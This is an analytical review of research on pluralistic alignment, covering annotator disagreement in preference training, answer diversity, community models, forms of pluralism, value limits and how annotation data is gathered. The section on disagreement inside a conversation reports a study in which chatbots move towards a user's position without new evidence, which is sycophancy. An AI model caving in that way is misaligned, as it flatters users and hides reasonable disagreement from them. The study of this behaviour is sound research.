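In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping annotators' disagreement changes a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to reply in a role, such as an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy.

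Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases. This figure is high partly because it counts any difference on a five-point scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". Each answer had about three raters, and three people choosing at random would disagree 96% of the time.

The researchers then trained seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on five versions of the toxicity ratings. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, so the results apply to reward models only by analogy. GPT-4o mini scored the toxicity of the models' new answers from 0 to 1.

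| Version of the data | What it kept for each answer | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every person's rating | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Random rater | One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | The shared rating, if everyone agreed | −0.039 |

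Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using the majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is meaningful and that suppressing it weakens alignment.

The amount of data could also explain these results. The researchers gave each demographic group the same number of ratings when comparing groups, but they don't mention doing the same for these five versions. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, so keeping every rating gave about three times as many labels as taking a majority vote. Requiring full consensus would have left only about 260 answers, which may be the main reason it did so badly.

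The result for averaging is harder to reconcile with their conclusion. Averaging also leaves one label per answer and discards disagreement, which is exactly what Santy and colleagues warn against, yet it achieved about 85% of the improvement over majority vote. It may help because it preserves degree. A mean of 3.7 rounds to 4, while a majority vote may give 3 or 5. Another experiment fits this reading, as a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225 and a two-point scale by 0.198, although the two-point version also dropped neutral ratings.

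Majority vote was also unusually weak here. Three people using a five-point scale will often give three different ratings, and the "majority" rating is then picked at random. This would explain why majority vote performed almost the same as choosing one rater at random. With 20 raters per answer, it might have done much better.

Lower toxicity doesn't show that a model is more pluralistic, since a chatbot that refused every request would also score very well. GPT-4o mini scored all the answers using one definition of toxicity. The researchers compared its scores with those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. They did not ask whether people with minority views preferred the resulting models.

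Models trained on women's ratings produced answers that scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those from models trained on men's ratings. If low toxicity were the goal, a developer might do best to discard the men's ratings, but that would not be pluralistic. Emotional-awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White raters' feedback than on Black raters'.

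These differences are small but statistically significant across the seven models, so whose ratings a developer uses does affect the result. However, Black participants' odds of rating the original answers as more emotionally aware were 44% higher than White participants', and conservatives' odds were 27% higher than liberals'. Ratings from people who are already satisfied provide less signal for changing the model. GPT-4o mini, not the raters, also decided what counted as an improvement. The differences therefore don't show that White or liberal raters are better judges of emotion.

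The training method had a larger effect than any of these factors. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, another training method, reduced it by 0.020.

### When the answers are too alike

Annotators can only disagree about the answers they are shown. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the answers are secular, an annotator who wants a religious one will choose by tone or length, and the dataset won't record what they wanted.

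Zhang and colleagues, who use this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that the problem is widespread. They showed everyday prompts to 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, participants chose between a default answer from a Llama model and three that the researchers had selected to reflect different values. Most prompts tested one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey: secular against traditional values, and self-expression against economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within every country.

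The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading language models. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the side of secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. On average, sets of four answers from the same model included a traditional one just 15% of the time. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help.

To test the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues had a GPT-4o-based judge pick whichever answer better fitted a given value, simulating an annotator who consistently prefers that value. With the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 models, four common training methods barely shifted a model towards the value. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers representing diverse values. Models fine-tuned on these answers beat the original models about 70 to 90% of the time. The same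 judge also scored the results and made some mistakes, but this was true for both sets of answers, which differed in their variety.

The remedy takes only one extra instruction. Zhang and colleagues used it to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt. The median annotator took part in 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn what a particular person prefers.

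### One target from a diverse pool

A developer who collects varied answers from varied annotators can still end up with a single training target. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. A person might say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Both answers are defensible, but training towards the more popular one could stop the model from giving the other.

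The researchers had 20 Malaysians judge three answers to each of 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics. Three people judged the answers to each prompt, and each person could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people, so picking a single winner would discard the other accepted answers.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one answer with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence that people saw merit in different answers. But in all four of Chua and colleagues' examples, all three participants had also accepted the winner, so choosing it would have reduced variety without giving any of them an answer they found unacceptable.

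Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model. A real one would give two popular answers similar scores instead of deleting the runner-up, which would be lost later, under strong optimisation, as in the 60–40 example. Their main argument doesn't depend on the 79%, though. Recruiting more Malaysians, or a more representative group, would make the scores more accurate, but a heavily optimised chatbot would still give nearly everyone the same date.

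## One model for everyone or models for particular communities

Developers could also build different models for different communities instead of looking for one that suits everybody. Santy and colleagues argue that "inclusive NLP" does not require every system to work for everyone. They praise specialised projects such as Masakhane-NER, a dataset for training software to find names in African-language text, and AfroLM, a language model. They also mention applications that adapt their design and functions to users' cultures, including work by co-author Katharina Reinecke.

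Most of these examples involve differences in language or design, not values. Yoruba speakers mostly agree on which words in a Yoruba sentence are names. They presumably agree less about how to discipline a child, so a model of "Yoruba values" would be much harder to define than a model of the Yoruba language.

The call for participatory design may carry over better. Santy and colleagues suggest methods such as storyboarding, in which future users help sketch how a system would work. They don't apply this to reward models, but a panel of community members could help write the prompts, candidate answers and rating instructions before anyone compares answers. That would address the problem of overly similar answers, which hiring more annotators can't solve.

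A small community may not be able to afford a model as capable as the leading chatbots, and many of its members will use those chatbots anyway. That is the main reason to want a general model that can serve many value systems.

### Three kinds of pluralism in one model

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. It cites NLPositionality among its evidence that language models often skew male, White, American, liberal and wealthy, although that study found no skew towards men and reported nothing on politics or wealth.

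Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should I move my elderly mother into a care home?" In the user's country, 50% of people would say the mother should live with family, 30% that a care home is fine, and 20% that she should decide for herself.

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting every reasonable answer. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a substantial part of the population would agree with it. The chatbot would explain all three views.
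- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully adopting a stated perspective. If the user asked for a Confucian view, the chatbot would reason from duties to parents.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as the population would. The chatbot would recommend living with family in 50% of conversations, a care home in 30%, and leaving it to the mother in 20%.

Distributional pluralism is a strange way to give advice, since each user gets one view at random. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating populations, for instance to test a survey.

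Several of NLPositionality's recommendations would supply data for these forms, though neither paper sets out the match in the table.

| Form | Data it needs | Recommendation that helps | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | The range of answers that people find reasonable | Recruit diverse annotators and keep their labels separate | A rule for what counts as reasonable |
| Steerable | Judgments from people who hold the perspective | Document annotators' backgrounds and build community datasets | Direct information about outlook, since demographics are a crude proxy |
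| Distributional | Each answer's share in a defined population | Publish disaggregated annotations | A representative sample with many people per question |

The last gap is large. If 60% of a population prefers an answer and ten randomly chosen people rate it, the observed share will fall between 40% and 80% only about nine times in ten. Recruiting diverse raters doesn't help close this gap, because a diverse group may not be representative. Sorensen and colleagues also advise comparing whole distributions of answers instead of group averages, which conflicts with NLPositionality's own method.

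Standard training works against distributional pluralism, as the 60–40 example showed. Sorensen and colleagues found the same tendency in real models. After alignment training, the Jensen–Shannon distance between a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's answers and those of Americans grew from 0.37 to 0.53. Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, interpret the effect of alignment more favourably. They found that aligned models write longer answers that combine several of the base model's, so each response contains some of the variety that was previously spread across many. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes deliberately training a single small model to do this.

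### Steering towards a value

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested how far prompts could move ten language models towards or away from 32 values, such as benevolence and conformity. They prompted each model to answer as someone who either valued or rejected one of them, strongly or slightly. Another model then ranked the answer among texts with known intensities of that value. The researchers chose ranking over direct scoring because models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value for 29% of texts under ranking, compared with 48% under direct scoring.

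Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved furthest. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet moved little, especially when told to reject benevolence. People hold many values at once, but the models handled combinations of values poorly. When given five values at different strengths, they mostly followed the strongest one. They also tended to play down the values they were supposed to reject instead of opposing them.

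Kim and colleagues also built value profiles of 22 American demographic groups from 5% of the OpinionQA data and had three models predict each group's most common answer. With these profiles, average accuracy was 2 to 5 percentage points higher than when the prompt only named the group, the kind of prompting that Elle found unreliable for reward models. The improvement was modest and varied by group. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4% for religious groups but fell for groups defined by region, education or income.

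Accurate answers don't prove that a model has been steered faithfully either. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that, in one domain, models reached similar accuracy even though they followed an organisation's values to very different degrees.

### Matching a population

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on the shares of Americans who chose each survey answer. On questions left out of training, the average Wasserstein distance from the public's answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the dataset. Adjusting the randomness of the original model's choices, with one setting for all questions, reduced the distance only to 0.17. Training on one topic also improved the match on nearly every other topic, so a developer may not need a survey on every issue.

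After the training, the model did worse on a general-knowledge test. Jo trained another copy on *Family Feud*, an American game show based on 100 people's answers to everyday questions. That copy often told jokes without punchlines and cut off about a third of its stories. The cause may be that it learned to give answers of a few words, more than that it learned to match a distribution, but Jo did not separate the two. The model had only one billion parameters, so these side effects may be smaller in larger models.

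### Disagreement inside a conversation

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that all three forms don't account for what happens in a single conversation. A chatbot that agrees with everyone will express a wide range of views overall, but no user will hear a view that differs from their own. In the care-home example, a daughter who has made up her mind would hear only that she is right.

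They want chatbots to acknowledge that a view is one among several, point out conflicts with other reasonable views, and change position only for good reasons. They tested this with two-turn conversations in which the user made a debatable claim and then insisted on it without new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's position in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of 100. Independent annotators judged that only 18% of Claude's changes of position and 11% of GPT-4o's had a principled basis.

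The share of principled changes is low partly because the user in the test never gave a reason to change. About a third of the claims were also already broadly correct. The overall score is harder to trust. It multiplies the marks for the three behaviours, so any reply that doesn't acknowledge its limits scores zero. Only 11.6% of Claude's second replies acknowledged their limits, so its average should be at most 0.116 if every conversation counted, but the paper reports 0.21. The 73% and 81% figures don't depend on that score and are enough to show that a model can adapt to users without exposing them to disagreement. Newer models have since replaced both of the models tested.

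### Combining community models with a general one

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tried a middle course in *Modular Pluralism*. They trained six small "community models" on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and Reddit posts, and connected them to a large general model. To produce an Overton answer, every community model comments on the question and the large model summarises the comments. For a steerable answer, the large model picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and bases its answer on that. For a distributional answer, it produces a separate set of probabilities dᵢ after reading each comment, and then combines them as

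d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

where the weights w add up to 1 and reflect each community's share of the population.

This approach lets a developer add a missing community without retraining the large model, even if its maker keeps the weights secret. The six original models improved the match with Americans' survey answers by 25.8% but with Nigerians' by only 9.3%. They made the match with Nigerians' answers slightly worse when used with the base version of Llama 2. Adding a seventh model trained on texts about African cultures reduced the distance from Nigerian and Kenyan answers by 6.7% on average. A community dataset of the kind Santy and colleagues want could improve the general system in this way, so developers need not choose between specialised and general models.

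However, the large model determines how much of each contribution survives. On average, only 51% of the community models' comments appeared in any form in the final answer. Kim and colleagues also found that the method was less accurate than simply naming the group (39.3% versus 56.6% with Qwen3). They ran it as a comparison for their own method, so they may not have achieved its best performance, but comments from weaker models may well mislead a stronger one.

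Jo objects that the method assumes each community model represents its population, which is hard to test. Left-leaning Reddit users are not a representative sample of left-leaning Americans, and setting w to the correct population share doesn't fix that. The African model represents its population even more roughly, since it covers a whole continent. Participatory design could help, because people from a community could at least examine the model's answers and reject them.

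### Who speaks for a community

Participation raises its own question of who gets to take part. A panel may consist of community leaders, or of whoever has a free afternoon. Santy and colleagues warn that relying on a few members of a marginalised group risks tokenising them. Sorensen and colleagues discuss choosing a representative jury and giving each juror a separate score for each answer. A "welfare function" then combines the scores:

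W = ((1/n) × Σ sᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here sᵢ is juror i's score and α sets how much weight the least satisfied jurors get. The formula gives the ordinary average at α = 0 and the geometric mean at α = 1, and it approaches the lowest score as α grows without limit.

Suppose eight of ten jurors from a religious community rate a traditional answer to the care-home question 9 out of 10, and the other two rate it 1. All ten rate a more open answer 6. The traditional answer wins on the ordinary average, 7.4 to 6, but the open one wins narrowly on the geometric mean, 6 to 5.8, and on the lowest score, 6 to 1. The same ratings therefore produce different "community values" depending on α, which somebody has to choose. The method also assumes that one juror's 9 means the same as another's.

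Keeping the scores separate is often better than merging them. Sorensen and colleagues note that people within a group may disagree, and suggest that an Overton approach could apply there too. A chatbot asked for a Catholic view of care homes could then explain where Catholics differ. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad categories can reduce people to stereotypes. This danger is greatest when a chatbot guesses someone's community, for example from their name or country, and answers accordingly. People who disagree with their community's traditional view then can't easily avoid it, as they could if they had to ask for it.

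### Values that a model should not serve

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should not reproduce some widely held values. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment, and surveys in which majorities in many countries oppose accepting gay people. In their view, faithfully representing every group's prejudices merely offers a choice of biases.

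They propose a fixed minimum standard for all AI systems. Developers should aim for competence, judged by results instead of user approval, while keeping systems factually accurate, honest and lawful. They welcome pluralism beyond that standard, and say systems should adapt to local language and customs and present a range of views on genuine trade-offs, such as individualism against collectivism. They consider advice incompetent if it ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age, so the care-home question is one where they want models to adapt.

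Some of their evidence doesn't show what people value. Around nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections, and 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery or connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. Someone who hates corruption could agree with both statements. The surveys on gay people and physical punishment are much better evidence that majorities or large minorities hold views that major AI companies publicly reject.

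Pluralists can reply that they never proposed serving every value. Sorensen and colleagues restrict Overton answers to reasonable ones, allow further restrictions for safety, and would rule out steering a model towards hate speech. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge this, but want developers to set such limits first and defend them openly instead of treating them as exceptions. They are persuasive on this point because the roadmap relies heavily on the term "reasonable" and defines it partly by how many people agree, even though large numbers of people can support something cruel.

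Kazeev and Phan's own floor is less complete than they suggest, though. Accuracy and competence could rule out recommending physical punishment, since there is evidence that it harms children. But they use "lawfulness" mainly to mean that officials apply rules predictably and to everyone, and a state could enforce a ban on gay relationships that way. Rejecting the ban requires a moral claim about people's rights, which is not one of the four components. Kazeev and Phan defend the floor against the charge of cultural bias by saying that each component has an external benchmark, but their scheme has no such benchmark for a right to equal treatment.

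The right approach also depends on whether a model is predicting people's values or giving advice based on them. A researcher forecasting a referendum on gay marriage needs a model that predicts opponents' votes accurately, but the same model should not tell a gay teenager that those opponents are right. Distributional pluralism suits the forecast, while advice calls for firm limits on the values a model may endorse. Those limits are harder to enforce with community models because, as Feng and colleagues point out, a hateful group could train one too.

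### Who will supply the data

All these approaches need judgments from people, preferably those whom existing datasets miss. Santy addressed this problem with different co-authors in *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*, a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual ways of collecting data erode people's own interest in the work. Their argument is relevant to who will provide data for pluralistic alignment, though that isn't the paper's subject.

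The first cause they identify is pay. They cite a classic experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Those who were promised a reward for drawing spent less of their free time on it afterward than the others did, and raters judged their rewarded drawings slightly worse. The second cause is fragmentation. Crowdwork platforms divide work into tasks that take seconds, so workers lose sight of its purpose and look for shortcuts, including having a chatbot do the task. This would be especially damaging for pluralistic alignment, because if a Kenyan annotator pastes in a chatbot's opinion, the dataset will record the chatbot's values as Kenyan.

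As alternatives, Santy and colleagues suggest games and other activities that people enjoy for their own sake. They cite LabintheWild, which supplied NLPositionality's volunteers, as a platform that has kept people's trust and interest for years.

The argument is more convincing about fragmentation than about pay. The children already liked drawing, so a reward could displace that interest, whereas few people compare chatbot answers for fun. Wikipedia's unpaid editors do excellent work, but they choose their subjects, so their example doesn't show that paid annotators would do better without the money. The paper reports no new experiment comparing paid and unpaid annotators.

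NLPositionality shows the limits of relying on volunteers. It collected about 38 annotations a day, a rate at which the roughly 100,000 comparisons that Christian and colleagues needed to reduce their reward models' inherited bias would take more than seven years. Most annotations came from people from English-speaking countries, and only 346 came from Latin America. The 2025 paper acknowledges that what motivates people varies between cultures, so an enjoyable activity may attract some groups and put off others. Using incentives sparingly is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper's warning about judging generated text on a voluntary platform "without adequate incentives".

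Fairness to contributors is a separate problem. LabintheWild's volunteers, some of them minors, received feedback on their answers instead of money. That seems reasonable for a short academic study. It would be much less reasonable for a company to train a commercial chatbot on their answers, or to ask communities that its products serve badly to fix those products for free. Santy and colleagues recognise that contributors deserve fair compensation, and describe how Stack Overflow users altered or deleted their posts after learning that others were profiting from them. They suggest rewarding people afterwards, so that the prospect of payment doesn't change their behaviour, but if a company did this regularly, contributors would soon expect to be paid.

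Developers could address fragmentation while still paying annotators. They could pay by the hour, give annotators whole conversations to judge, and let them explain their answers or propose better ones. This would cost more per label, but it wouldn't limit the annotators to people who can afford to work for nothing.
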